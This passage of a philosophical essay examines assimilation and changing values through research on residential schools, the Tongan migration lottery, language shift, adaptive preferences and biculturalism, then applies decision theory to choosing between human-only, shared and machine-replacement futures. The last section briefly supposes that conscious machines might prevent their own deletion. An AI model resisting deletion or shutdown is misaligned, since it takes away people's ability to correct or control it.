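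Economists have since studied how the schools affected the adult lives of the pupils who survived. The effect is hard to measure because officials didn't choose pupils at random. In the 1950s and early 1960s, they classed between 40% and 75% of the children in Canada's residential schools as neglected, so former pupils might have been poorer than their neighbours even if the schools had done them no harm.

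Feir (2013), in *The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy*, addressed this problem by using the history of the schools' closure. The Canadian government wanted to close the schools from 1945, but the Catholic Church resisted. The Church seems to have resisted less where many non-Indigenous Catholics lived, perhaps because it had other institutions there, and attendance fell faster in those places. A child's chance of going to a residential school therefore depended partly on how Catholic the surrounding area had been in 1941, which had nothing to do with the child's own family. Feir used this variation to estimate how the schools themselves affected people who answered a 1991 survey.

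| Outcome in 1991 | Former pupils | Others | Estimated effect of attending, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 48% | 49% | +17, among those who reached high school |
| Had a job | 39% | 49% | +15 |
| Received government transfers | 37% | 27% | −16 |
| Lived in an Aboriginal community | 56% | 35% | −16 |
| Took part in traditional activities | 15% | 7% | −10 |

In the uncorrected comparison, former pupils were less likely to work and more likely to keep up traditional activities. Feir's correction reversed both results. She found that the schools made people more likely to finish high school and have a job, and less likely to take part in traditional activities or to speak an Aboriginal language at home (by 8 percentage points). These findings depend on the correction, which would be misleading if, for example, employers' prejudice against Indigenous people faded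 faster in Catholic areas for reasons unrelated to the schools.

Even if the estimates are right, they compare residential schools with the alternatives children had, not with an undisturbed Indigenous childhood. Those alternatives were often an underfunded day school or a public school where teachers sent children home for being dirty and some pupils spent two hours on the bus each way. Among people who had lived away from home while at school, Feir found that those who had boarded elsewhere, mostly with white families, were if anything more assimilated, economically and culturally, than those who had gone to residential schools. So the schools probably changed people mainly by taking them away from home, and punishing children for speaking their languages seems to have made them suffer without changing them much further.

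Feir also used approved compensation claims to estimate how much abuse there had been at each school in each decade. Although there were economic gains on average, there were none in the most abusive 1%. That result is based on only about 70 people, but Feir reached a similar conclusion in the version published in 2016.

In *The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools* (2018), Matthew Gregg compared reservations in the United States and found that those that had sent a larger share of their pupils to distant boarding schools between 1911 and 1932 now have higher incomes, less poverty and more high school graduates. They also have smaller families and more people who speak only English. Gregg found the same pattern when he used distance from a boarding school that later closed to predict how many children a reservation had sent. The data cover reservations as they are now, so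 they don't show how former pupils who moved away fared.

Some of these results count as gains only by certain standards. The officials who ran the schools saw a community that speaks only English as a success, but a grandmother who can't talk to her grandchildren sees it as the main thing that went wrong. Smaller families might mean that women have more control over their lives, or that people have lost the kind of household they wanted. Gregg called the changes "assimilation gains" but warned against reading the paper as an endorsement of coercive assimilation, in a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in 2017. He thought costs to the first generation, which he couldn't observe, might outweigh the gains.

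The evidence on health and on the next generation is mixed. *Indian Residential Schools, Height, and Body Mass Post-1930* found that Canada's residential schools made pupils taller on average and more likely to have a healthy weight as adults. These effects appeared mostly after the 1950s, when the schools faced stricter health rules and officials sent some children there partly because they needed medical care. In the United States, a researcher studied more than 700 former pupils from the Northern Plains and linked their treatment at school to worse health in later life (account republished by Giving Compass). *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education* (Feir, 2015) found that children whose mothers had attended residential schools had better health but did worse in education.

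A gain in income does not justify taking children by force, and no survivor's salary can make up for the deaths of other children. The surveys could include only people who lived long enough to answer them. The governments could also have built good schools near the children's homes and let parents decide, as many Indigenous parents wanted. At most, these studies can show that some survivors later earned more than they would have under the bad alternatives the same governments had left them.

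Some former pupils do speak well of their schools. Diane Hirshberg and Suzanne Sharp interviewed 61 Alaska Native adults who had gone to boarding schools or lived with families in town to attend school. They recorded good and bad experiences, and asked whether people had had a choice about going. Canada's commission also heard from people who were grateful for friends, sports or a particular teacher. We should believe them, but it matters what they are approving of. A woman can be glad that she learned to read and still condemn the officials who took her from her mother, because she could have learned to read without being taken.

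### A lottery for leaving home

People who migrate to change their lives usually differ from those who stay behind in ambition, health or family ties, so comparing the two groups doesn't tell us what moving did. A New Zealand lottery unintentionally allows a better comparison. The country lets about 250 people a year move there from Tonga, a Pacific island kingdom, and the lottery decides which applicants get the chance, though winners still have to find a job. Because the winners are chosen at random, the losers' lives show roughly what the winners' lives would have been like if they had stayed in Tonga.

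For *Miserable Migrants?* (2012), Stillman, Gibson and colleagues surveyed 101 migrant households and 124 households of losing applicants in 2005, and reinterviewed as many as they could in 2008. The table gives their estimates of the effects of moving, which account for winners who never left.

| Measure | After about one year | After about four years |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | Roughly doubled | Roughly quadrupled |
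| Happiness, from 1 to 5 | No change | Down 0.8 |
| Rest of the mental health score, from 4 to 20 | Up 1.8 | Up about 3 |
| Place on a ladder from poorest to richest, 10 steps | Not asked | No change |
| Place on a ladder of respect, 10 steps | Not asked | Down 0.9 |
| Whether income meets needs, from 1 to 4 | Not asked | Up at least 0.2 |

Whether moving from Tonga to New Zealand made life better depends on the measure. The migrants were much richer and felt calmer and less downhearted, but they said they were happy less of the time. They were also less respected, understandably, since many had been teachers, nurses or civil servants in Tonga and started out in New Zealand as cleaners, labourers and farmhands.

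The researchers also asked the migrants where they had stood on the two ladders when they last lived in Tonga. On average, men put themselves about three-quarters of a step higher in wealth and two-thirds of a step higher in respect than they remembered being in Tonga. Women reported a similar rise in wealth and no change in respect. But compared with the lottery losers, the migrants had not risen on the wealth ladder and had fallen on the respect ladder, so they seem to have remembered their old positions as lower than they were.

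They may have been judging their old lives by a new standard rather than lying or deceiving themselves. Someone who has seen how rich people live in Auckland may decide that a family she once thought comfortable was quite poor. For the same reason, a step on a ladder in Tonga may not mean the same as a step in New Zealand, so the comparison with the losers isn't perfect either. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that people who have moved can report an improvement that doesn't show up when researchers compare them with similar people who stayed. These migrants had gone willingly, as adults, and nobody had punished them for speaking Tongan. Someone who grew up in a boarding school has much less to go on when she tries to remember life before it.

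The migrants' decision to stay is also evidence. Gibson, McKenzie and colleagues, in *The Long-Term Impacts of International Migration*, followed up people from the same lotteries about ten years after they had applied. The migrants were earning 271% more than they would have in Tonga and still had better mental health, and the researchers found no return migration. The migrants were free to leave, but by then many had children who had grown up in New Zealand, and going back would have meant giving up most of their income and a state pension. Some might have preferred to live in Tonga on a New Zealand wage, but they didn't have that option.

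The lottery can't show whether moving would suit people who never applied. The researchers also didn't measure how much of their culture the migrants kept. In Berry's terms, a family that speaks Tongan at home and goes to a Tongan church has integrated rather than assimilated. The migrants' immediate families shared in the gains, but the study found no measurable effect on relatives who stayed in Tonga.

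### A father's pride

Some people value a change because of what it does for their children. In 1992 a group of linguists called on their profession to help save endangered languages. In a reply, the phonetician Peter Ladefoged described working in Kenya with a speaker of Dahalo, a language that only a few hundred people still spoke. He asked the man whether his teenage sons spoke it. The man said they could still understand it but spoke only Swahili. He was smiling, proud that his sons had been to school and knew things he didn't. Ladefoged asked who he was to say the man was wrong.

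In *Another view of endangered languages*, Ladefoged (1992) also pointed out that governments can have good reasons to promote a common language. Tanzania's government saw the spread of Swahili as an important part of its effort to unite its people. The linguist Salikoko Mufwene later took up Ladefoged's question in *Language Endangerment*, where he complained that linguists had written very little about what people themselves gain and lose when they change languages.

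Nancy Dorian, who had studied the decline of Gaelic in northern Scottish fishing villages for decades, replied to Ladefoged in 1993. She thought he had seen the family at only one stage of a longer process. Parents often give up a language when it marks them as poor or backward. Their children or grandchildren, once they feel secure in the new language, may want the old one back and ask why nobody taught it to them. Dorian also denied that linguists who stay out of the matter are being neutral, since languages usually die because their speakers have little power.

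Ladefoged was right that an outsider shouldn't tell a father that his pride is a mistake, and Dorian was right that the father can't speak for grandchildren who don't exist yet. But the grandchildren's regret wouldn't settle the question either, because they would already have the security that Swahili had given them. They might miss Dahalo and still be unwilling to give up what their family got in exchange.

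It also isn't clear whether the father was proud only that his sons knew Swahili, or also that they didn't speak Dahalo. He clearly valued the schooling, but that doesn't mean he valued the loss of the language. Many people in East Africa speak two or three languages, so his sons could perhaps have had both. If someone had offered him a school that taught in Swahili and also kept Dahalo going, we would learn much more from his answer. The villagers in the high valley are in the same position, because the government has offered them a school only in the national language. Accepting it would show only that they prefer it to no school.

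### Wanting what is available

People who have few options may come to want only what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), titled after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. These preferences form without the person intending it, because it hurts to go on wanting something out of reach. Elster distinguished them from preferences people form by deliberately training themselves to be content with what they have, or by learning from experience what they like.

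One of Elster's examples was the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people preferred country life while they lived in the country, and came to prefer the city after they moved there. Elster thought that whether we can say the move made them better off depends on why they changed their minds. If they learned something about city life by trying it, the new preference should survive a return to the country. If they had merely adjusted to what was available, they would probably prefer the country again once they moved back.

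This gives us a test, at least in principle. The young man in Franklin's story passes it, because he had a good estate, tried living on it, and still preferred the woods. Neither the Dahalo speaker nor the accountant has taken the test. The accountant has never gone back to the valley for more than a holiday.

Elster also noticed the opposite tendency, to want something because it is out of reach. A grandson who has never heard the old language may imagine that life was warmer and more meaningful when everyone spoke it. So regret about assimilation can be as unreliable as approval of it.

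Nussbaum made adaptive preferences part of her case for a list of capabilities. In *Women and Human Development*, she described Jayamma, who had carried bricks in southern India for decades. Women at the kiln did heavier work than men for less pay and could never be promoted. Jayamma didn't complain, because she thought that was how things were. If we judged her life only by whether she was satisfied, we would have to say there was nothing to put right. Nussbaum preferred to ask what Jayamma was able to do and be.

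But the idea is dangerous when powerful people use it. An official who wants the villagers to move can say that they love their valley only because they have never known anything else. If they protest, he can treat the protest as more evidence that he is right. This reasoning can lead to what happened with the boarding schools, where officials overrode parents who objected, and many of the children they classed as neglected may have been well cared for by families whose customs the officials didn't understand. The elder can equally say that the accountant has merely adjusted to her cramped flat and long hours. If every preference is suspect because circumstances shaped it, nobody's opinion counts, and whoever is strongest decides.

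The American philosopher Serene Khader tried to avoid this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She thought we have reason to question a preference when it is bad for a person's basic well-being, formed in bad conditions, and likely to change if the person had better options and a chance to think about them. But she didn't think people with such preferences had lost the ability to decide for themselves. A woman who eats last so that her husband won't beat her may be choosing the best of the terrible options she has. Khader proposed talking with people about what they want and improving their options, rather than overruling them.

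### When later approval counts

When people approve of the way of life they were assimilated into, their approval is better evidence if they also know the one they left. A captive taken from New England at thirty knew more about life there than one taken at three. But people can also know part of a life well, as a former pupil who can't remember her village may still know what hunger at school was like.

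It also counts for more if she could go back. Besides being able to make the journey, she would need a community that still exists, that would accept her, and whose language she still speaks. The Tongan migrants could return, though they would have lost a lot by doing so. Plenty Coups could not have gone back to hunting buffalo, so his decision to work with the government shows only what he thought was the best option left, not whether farming was better than the old life.

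The hardest condition to apply is that the change itself must not have produced the approval. Taken literally, this would rule out everyone's approval, because every upbringing, including the elder's, shapes a person's values. It is more useful to ask whether the person would have approved even if the change had been bad for her. If a school teaches all its pupils to praise it and punishes those who don't, their praise is almost no evidence that the school is good. Praise is better evidence if pupils from kind schools give it and pupils from cruel schools don't, because it then depends on how the schools treated them. Approval also counts for more when it comes from someone who resisted the change, or who praises some parts of it and condemns others.

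Even approval that meets all these conditions covers only the person who gives it. The accountant can't approve on behalf of her grandmother, who died without anyone to perform the rites with, or on behalf of a classmate who killed himself in the city. And if someone forced the change on her, her approval doesn't make that right.

Researchers could test much of this. They could ask applicants in a migration lottery to rate their lives before the draw, then ask winners and losers the same questions for many years. They could then check the winners' memories of home against their original answers. To see whether people in both countries use the ladders in the same way, researchers could ask everyone to rate the same few imaginary families. They should ask about language, ritual and friendship as well as income, and include the relatives who stayed behind.

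Another experiment would be to offer some migrants a paid year at home, with their jobs and visas held open. If those who accepted still preferred the city afterwards, Elster would have reason to think they had learned something. If most changed their minds, their earlier approval would look more like adjustment. Before deciding about the school, the villagers could similarly pay for a few of its former pupils to spend a year in the valley, from ploughing to harvest, and then ask them again.

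## When one person holds conflicting standards

A former pupil who spends a year back in the valley may not come away with a single verdict. During the harvest rites, she might think no job is worth missing them for. Two weeks later, while reading a letter aloud to a neighbour who can't read, she might think the school was the best thing that ever happened to the place. Throughout, she holds standards from more than one value context, and those standards conflict.

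### Double consciousness

The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois gave the best-known description of such a conflict in *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903). When he was a boy in New England, his classmates exchanged visiting cards, and a girl new to the school refused his. He realised that white people had shut him out of their world. He later wrote that Black Americans have a "double consciousness", a sense of always looking at themselves through the eyes of others and measuring their souls "by the tape of a world that looks on in amused contempt and pity". They also have "two unreconciled strivings", one American and one Black.

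Having conflicting aims is a different problem from knowing that others look down on you. Du Bois described a Black craftsman who wanted to escape white people's scorn for his people as mere labourers, and who also wanted to do the plain work that poor Black people needed. He was only half committed to each aim, so he did neither well. Both aims were his own, so he had to find some way to balance them. But a person can know how others judge him, and be hurt by it, without accepting their standard. An accountant who winces at her mother's accent in a city shop may look down on the accent herself, or she may only expect the shopkeeper to sneer.

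Du Bois wanted to merge the two selves into a better one without losing either, which is close to what Berry called integration. He also thought living with two selves gave Black Americans a kind of "second-sight".

### Dragons, flags and fish

Psychologists have tested whether people who know two cultures switch between them. In "Multicultural Minds" (2000), Ying-yi Hong, Michael Morris, Chi-yue Chiu and Verónica Benet-Martínez described experiments with students in Hong Kong who knew both Chinese and Western culture well. Some students looked at Chinese images, such as a dragon, and others at American ones, such as the flag. All of them then considered why one fish in a picture was swimming ahead of a group. Earlier research suggested that Americans tend to explain such a scene by the fish itself, which might be leading the others, while Chinese people tend more to explain it by the group,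 which might be chasing the fish. Students who had seen the Chinese images favoured the group explanation more than those who had seen the American ones.

The dragon picture's effect suggests that the culture a person reasons from depends partly on what she is looking at. In 2002 Benet-Martínez and other colleagues found that this effect varied among Chinese Americans. Those who saw their two cultures as compatible responded like the Hong Kong students, but those who felt the cultures were at odds tended to respond in the opposite way, giving more Chinese explanations after seeing American images.

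*Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?* reports six later experiments in Hong Kong, none of which reproduced the effect. The researchers preregistered all six, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting data. They tested adults as well as students, used materials in English as well as Chinese, and had 1,538 participants in the last three experiments alone. They point out that Hong Kong has changed a great deal since Britain handed it to China in 1997, so its people may no longer be bicultural in the old way. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* reports that cultural images did change such explanations there, in a first study with about 120 people.

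Perhaps the effect is real and has shifted as the culture changed. But many findings that a brief reminder changes people's behaviour have failed to replicate, and one small success in a new place doesn't outweigh six failures in the old one.

Explaining a fish is also very different from judging how to live. Oyserman and Lee (2008) pooled experiments that prompted people to think in individualist or collectivist terms, and found moderate effects on how people thought but only small effects on their values. In a 1999 experiment, American students who circled words like "we" and "ours" in a story endorsed collectivist values more than students who circled "I" and "mine". A preregistered replication, *Self-construal priming does not shift self-descriptions, value endorsement, or social obligation judgment* (Wu, 2021), found no such difference.

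So there is little evidence that a passing reminder changes a person's standards, but people may still hold more than one set. The nurse who judges bluntness differently at work and at dinner learned to do so over years in both places, and we can't learn much about that from experiments with pictures.

### Moral choices in a foreign language

Language might seem more likely than pictures to switch a person from one standard to another, because people use it all day and learn much of their morality through it. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked people to imagine standing on a footbridge as a small train approached five people on the track. The only way to save the five was to push a heavy man off the bridge into the train's path. In the larger of two experiments, with 725 participants, 18% of those who read the problem in their native language said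 they would push him, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language.

People were more willing to push the man when the dilemma was in a foreign language, whether that was English or Spanish. Among native Spanish speakers, 19% would push him in Spanish and 47% in English. Among native English speakers, 18% would push him in English and 40% in Spanish. This is evidence against the idea that bilingual people have one morality for each language. The researchers also excluded Spanish speakers who had lived in an English-speaking country for more than ten months, so most of them did not live in two cultures.

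Costa and colleagues thought a foreign language weakens emotion. In a less upsetting version, about 80% of people would switch the train to a track with one man on it to save the five, in either language. But Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that a foreign language weakened emotion in both versions and that this didn't explain the change in people's choices. They suggested that people have less access to moral and social norms in a language they didn't grow up with.

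Later research found a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 19 papers with 9,672 participants. For dilemmas like the footbridge, where people would do the harm directly, the average effect was 0.32 standard deviations. That would raise 18% to about 28%, well short of 44%. There was no reliable effect for dilemmas like the switch. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites another meta-analysis with the same pattern and an even smaller effect. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) reports two preregistered studies that found no difference in what people decided. In the first study, though, people using a foreign language took longer, felt less sure and changed their answers more often.

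People who grew up with two languages are closer to the villagers' children. In *Meanness trumps language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023) gave 52 students who had spoken Catalan and Spanish from an early age 16 dilemmas, half in each language, and the language made no difference. But Hu and colleagues describe an earlier study of people who spoke both Italian and Venetian, a regional language they had learned as infants. They made different choices in the two languages, even though both stirred similar emotions. The researchers thought this was because of where people had learned each language. If so, this is a case of different value contexts, though the Catalan result shows it doesn't happen to everyone.

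*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review, gives some evidence that using a foreign language may help a person view her own conflict more neutrally. People using a foreign language are less likely to change their choices when someone describes the same risk as deaths instead of lives saved. But they also tend to judge serious crimes less harshly and to find selfish lies more acceptable. This leniency doesn't make them more impartial if it comes from caring less about the wrong.

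### Whether two cultures are good for a person

Many people live with two cultures for decades, and psychologists disagree about how much this helps them. In 2013 Angela-MinhTu Nguyen and Benet-Martínez combined 83 studies with 23,197 participants. People who were more bicultural were better adjusted, both in their mental health and in areas such as school and work. Adjustment was more strongly linked to biculturalism than to attachment to either culture alone.

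Kinga Bierwiaczonek and Jonas Kunst reanalysed this evidence in 2021 and found a much weaker link. They also combined 19 studies that had followed 6,791 people over time, and found that how people related to the two cultures at one point barely predicted later changes in their adjustment. Biculturalism could go with good adjustment without causing it, because someone who is cheerful and has plenty of friends may find it easier to take part in two cultures.

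Nguyen, Benet-Martínez, Berry and others replied in 2023 with an analysis of three multinational data sets, which still showed a small positive link. Bierwiaczonek, Kunst and another colleague answered that results differed so much between groups that an average was hard to interpret. That seems right, given how differently societies treat newcomers. A Black American in 1903 and a Swede who has moved to Norway might both have two cultures, but only the Black American would have faced the contempt Du Bois described.

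These studies can't establish which of her standards a person should follow. A high adjustment score usually means that a person is satisfied, has few symptoms and is doing well at school or work. An elder who thinks a granddaughter has neglected the spirits would still think so after learning that she was well adjusted.

### When counting contexts leads in a circle

If a person's contexts rank her options differently, she might count each ranking as a vote. Suppose a villager can stay in the village, move to the city or go abroad. By her family's standards, the village is best, then the city, then abroad. By the standards of her work, the city is best, then abroad, then the village. Her congregation has a large community overseas and distrusts the city, so by its standards abroad is best, then the village, then the city.

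The village ranks above the city in two of the three contexts, the city ranks above going abroad in two, and going abroad ranks above the village in two. The majority rankings therefore form a cycle, even though the ranking within each context is sensible. The French philosopher Condorcet described such cycles in voting in 1785.

Her choice may then depend on the order in which she compares the options. If she compares the village with the city first, the village wins, then loses to going abroad. If she starts with the city and going abroad, the city wins, then loses to the village. The option she leaves until last always wins. An official who wanted her to choose the city would only have to get her to compare the other two first.

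She could instead accept a ranking only when all three contexts agree, as with the partial orderings of ways of life. That removes the circle, but here it also leaves every pair unranked. Or she could score the options and add up the scores. Totals can't go in a circle, because they are just numbers. These invented scores fit the rankings above:

| Context | Village | City | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
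| Family | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Work | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Congregation | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Total if work counts twice | 25 | 26 | 22 |

The village now scores higher, but the city scores higher if work counts twice. The scores help only if a point from her congregation is worth as much as a point from her work, and she can't settle that using the standards of either context.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. He was writing about how a society could combine its members' rankings, but the proof also applies to combining one person's rankings from different contexts. Suppose we want a rule that turns any set of rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. If one option ranks above another in every context, it should also rank above it overall. The overall order of two options should depend only on their order in each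 context. And no single context's ranking should always determine the overall one. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all three conditions.

Some people seem to choose in circles. In a 1954 article, the mathematician Kenneth May reported asking 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. A student who chose whichever partner was better on more qualities would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Seventeen students chose in a circle, all in this direction.

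The other 45 gave consistent rankings, so circular preferences are possible but not inevitable. The 17 whose choices were circular may not have had settled preferences of that kind. The students preferred the first partner to the second by 39 to 23, the second to the third by 57 to 5, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. If each student had decided every pair independently with those odds, about 19 would have made the same circular choices. May would have had to ask the 17 again to find out whether they stood by their choices.

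A villager who notices that her preferences form a circle can stop comparing the options in pairs and consider all three together. She might also decide that her congregation should have no say in where she works. But she would then be deciding how much authority each context has, which the votes can't determine.

### Becoming someone who judges differently

So far the villager has held all her standards at once, but she may also expect to replace some of them. The American philosopher L. A. Paul examined choices that could lead to such a change in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience can teach a person something she couldn't have learned without it, as when someone blind from birth learns what it is like to see colour. It can also change what she cares about. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both, and one of her main examples is having a first child.

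On the usual account of rational choice, a person works out how good each possible outcome would be for her and how likely it is, then picks the option with the best prospects. Paul thinks this method fails when the choice is transformative. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what being one would be like for her, so she can't say how good it would be. And if her preferences will change, she doesn't know which ones to use. Blackford quotes Paul asking, "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?"

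Critics reply that people can ask those who have already been through the experience. If nine out of ten emigrants the villagers know are glad they left, that seems useful to know. Paul thinks a person can't learn from such reports what the experience would be like for her in particular. That standard may be too strict, since people sensibly take a doctor's advice about a pain they have never had. But even if the villager knew exactly how satisfied she would be, she still wouldn't know how much her future self's opinion should count. Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what they would become, a reason that suits a curious young woman better than a widow who wants to know whether anyone will bury her properly.

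### Giving weight to later selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a way to count both sets of values. He treats a person's selves at different times rather like members of a group, and combines their values by giving each self a weight.

Suppose a villager's present self gives assimilating a 3 and staying a 7. If she assimilates, her later self will give that life a 9. If she stays, her later self will give village life an 8. Let w be the weight of her present self, from 0 to 1, so that her later self gets the rest:

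Assimilating = 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

Staying = 7w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − w

Assimilating wins only if 9 − 6w is greater than 8 − w, which means that w must be less than a fifth.

| Weight of present self | Assimilating | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

Unlike the judgments of the accountant and the farmer, who would each be glad of their own upbringing, these later selves' ratings don't simply cancel out, because one self is a point gladder than the other. But the case for assimilating depends on that one point. If the assimilated self rated her life an 8 instead, assimilating could never come out ahead, however little weight the present self's view received. The 8 and the 9 also come from two possible women with different values, who may use the scale differently, as the migrants from Tonga may have done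 when they looked back on their old lives.

It is also unclear how to choose the weights. If every remaining year of her life counted equally, a woman of twenty who expected to live to eighty would give her present year about a sixtieth of the total weight, so the values of her future selves would nearly always outweigh her present ones. Pettigrew lets people give more weight to some selves than to others, and thinks it can matter how much a later self has in common with the present one. Giving less weight to later selves who have little in common with her would protect the villager's present values from a self who cared about none of them. But if her present values were poor, it would also make the changes that would do her most good harder to justify.

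Parfit gave an example that counts against giving later selves more weight. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit a great estate and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals in middle age, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise never to cancel it, even if he later begs her to. Many readers think she should keep the promise. They wouldn't feel the same if a boy of seven had made her promise never to let him stop collecting beetles. The difference seems to lie in the merits of the two aims, which we leave out if we weight selves only by when they exist.

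Someone who gives great weight to her later selves has to explain what to do about a drug that would make her delighted with anything. One answer is to discount selves whose satisfaction comes from manipulation or, as with adaptive preferences, from having no alternative. That is reasonable, but it requires a standard for good and bad ways of changing, which can't come from adding up the selves.

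### Choosing by present values

Blackford avoids the problem of weights by holding that people can choose and act only on the basis of the values they have now. He doubts that it makes sense to say that other values have authority over a person regardless of what she cares about. She can still come to value different things, because her present values can include an openness to changing them. Children generally want to grow up, although they sense that adults care about different things. A medical student expects and wants to come out of her training with a doctor's priorities.

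Blackford draws on a distinction that the American philosopher Agnes Callard made in *Aspiration* (2018). In an aspiration, a person tries to acquire the values that go with a particular role. In an adventure, like a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", she has no definite idea of what she will come to value. A villager who leaves today can have an aspiration, since she has watched cousins become clerks and nurses, whereas the first person to leave the village had an adventure. Blackford thinks that radical enhancement would also be an adventure because nobody has done it, which is one of his reasons for wanting it to come in stages.

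The same reasoning applies to societies, though the first society to go through a change has no earlier example to watch. Like Hanson, he thinks that if people had foreseen such changes, they might have blocked some that now seem good, such as the loosening of many sexual taboos. He takes this as a reason to value openness, but the changes helped shape the people who now approve of them, so the same doubt applies to their approval.

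The appeal to openness also needs some limit, because if the villager is open to any values at all, her openness gives her no reason to prefer the city to a cult. But she isn't very open if she considers only values she already approves of. Blackford could say that her other present values set the limit. For instance, she might not want to become cruel. That works well enough when those values are decent, but a young man who is proud of bride capture might use his to rule out becoming someone who is ashamed of it.

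Callard would raise a different objection. She thinks a person who signs up for a music class hoping to come to love music already has a reason that her present values don't fully explain, because she is trying to grasp something whose worth she can't yet see. In Callard's view, she is accountable to the self she is trying to become. This describes the experience well, but people have also struggled for years to love things that weren't worth loving.

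Blackford is probably right that a person has to start from what she cares about now, since even a decision to trust her later self is one she would make now. But this gives little guidance to someone with two cultures if her family, work and congregation have different standards, because the conflict is among the values she already holds.

### Deciding between one's own standards

Suppose the health worker learns that some men from her village plan to seize her cousin, and she calls the police. She could defend the call in the village's terms, since the cousin is family and the village expects families to protect their own, though a relativist might say that she has taken the city's side. The men's relatives could also appeal to village custom. The health worker's conflict supports Moody-Adams's point that members of a culture disagree about what it stands for, although the elder speaks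 as if the village had one fixed viewpoint. The health worker also brings what she learned elsewhere to the argument.

The health worker can compare the standards of village and city without using another standard that is neutral between them, though some universalists might say she needs one. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. She can likewise rely on her loyalty to her cousin while she questions her loyalty to the village, and at another time do the reverse, so she never has to set aside all her values at once.

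Another health worker with the same upbringing and training might think just as hard and stay silent. If some standard holds whatever anyone accepts, at least one of the two women may be mistaken. Otherwise, each may have done all that anyone could ask of her. Both would feel torn in either case, so feeling torn doesn't show whether such a standard exists. The cousin doesn't want the men to take her, and that is a better place to look for a reason.

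## Choosing about machine successors without an agreed standard

The health worker torn between village and city could at least find out what her cousin wanted, but people deciding about machine successors can't ask the successors, who don't exist yet, or the humans who might live beside them in two centuries. They are also unlikely to agree on a standard before they have to choose. Some want the future to contain as much well-being as possible, others want it to go well by human standards, and neither side has refuted the other.

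### Three futures

Suppose there are three options: machines replace humanity completely, humans keep the world to themselves and never build machines that feel or govern, or the two share the world. One panel scores each option from 0 to 100 by total welfare, a second by human standards, and a third by how well different traditions could go on learning from and criticising each other. All the scores are invented.

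| Future | Total welfare | Human standards | Dialogue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 100 | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| Kept to humans | 10 | 100 | 60 | 170 |
| Shared | 70 | 70 | 80 | 220 |

With equal weights, the shared future wins easily. But someone who cares more about welfare will multiply the welfare scores before adding. Replacement scores 30 points higher than the shared future on welfare and 140 lower on the other two standards combined, so it wins if a point of welfare counts for more than 140/30, or about 4.7, points on either of the other standards. If a point of welfare counts for less than a sixth of a point on the others, the human future wins.

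| Welfare multiplied by | Full replacement | Kept to humans | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 161 | 157 |
| 1 | 110 | 170 | 220 |
| 4 | 410 | 200 | 430 |
| 5 | 510 | 210 | 500 |

The multiplier is an exchange rate between standards, and none of the three standards determines it. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the panels could have used other units, and changing one panel's scale changes the exchange rate. An advocate of replacement might object that the table makes a machine world only ten times as good as a human one on welfare, when Hong imagined a ratio of a thousand. An opponent might say that human extinction deserves minus 10,000 by human standards, not 0.

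### Deciding without adding

One alternative is to reject any option that is very bad by any live standard, meaning one that many people still hold after hearing the objections to it. Each panel sets its own cutoff score, so nobody has to convert scores from one standard to another. If every panel sets the cutoff at 5, only replacement is rejected. At 20, only the shared future remains, and at 75, every option is rejected.

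The panels may also disagree about what "very bad" means. The first might call it a disaster to miss nine-tenths of the possible welfare. Others will see nothing terrible in a world where everyone who exists has a good life. And the rule gives a veto to anyone whose standard counts as live, including a sect that considers every thinking machine an abomination. The rule works best for ruling out futures that fail by several standards at once. For example, if machines replaced us and turned out to feel nothing, there would be no welfare, no humans and probably nobody who cared about any tradition.

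People could also bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the highest product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree. If failure would be worth 0 to everyone, the products are 0 for replacement, 60,000 for the human future and 392,000 for the shared one. Multiplying the welfare scores by 5 multiplies every product by 5 and keeps the options in the same order, so the choice no longer depends on the exchange rate.

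The result now depends on what happens without a deal. If humans would keep the world to themselves, the second panel already has its 100 and would lose 30 by sharing. If somebody would build successors anyway, the first panel has no reason to settle for 70. All three panels gain from sharing only if having no deal would be worse for each of them, perhaps because a race to build machines would end in war. As in Harman's bargain between rich and poor, the terms reflect who is strong, and future people and machines take no part in the bargaining.

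Parties who can't agree on the best future may still agree to keep the other options open. Replacing people with machines can't be undone, but people who keep the world to themselves can still build machines later. A shared future would also be hard to undo, because deleting millions of conscious machines after a change of mind would be wrong, and the machines might prevent it. Reversibility therefore favours a human future for now, even though the shared future had the highest total.

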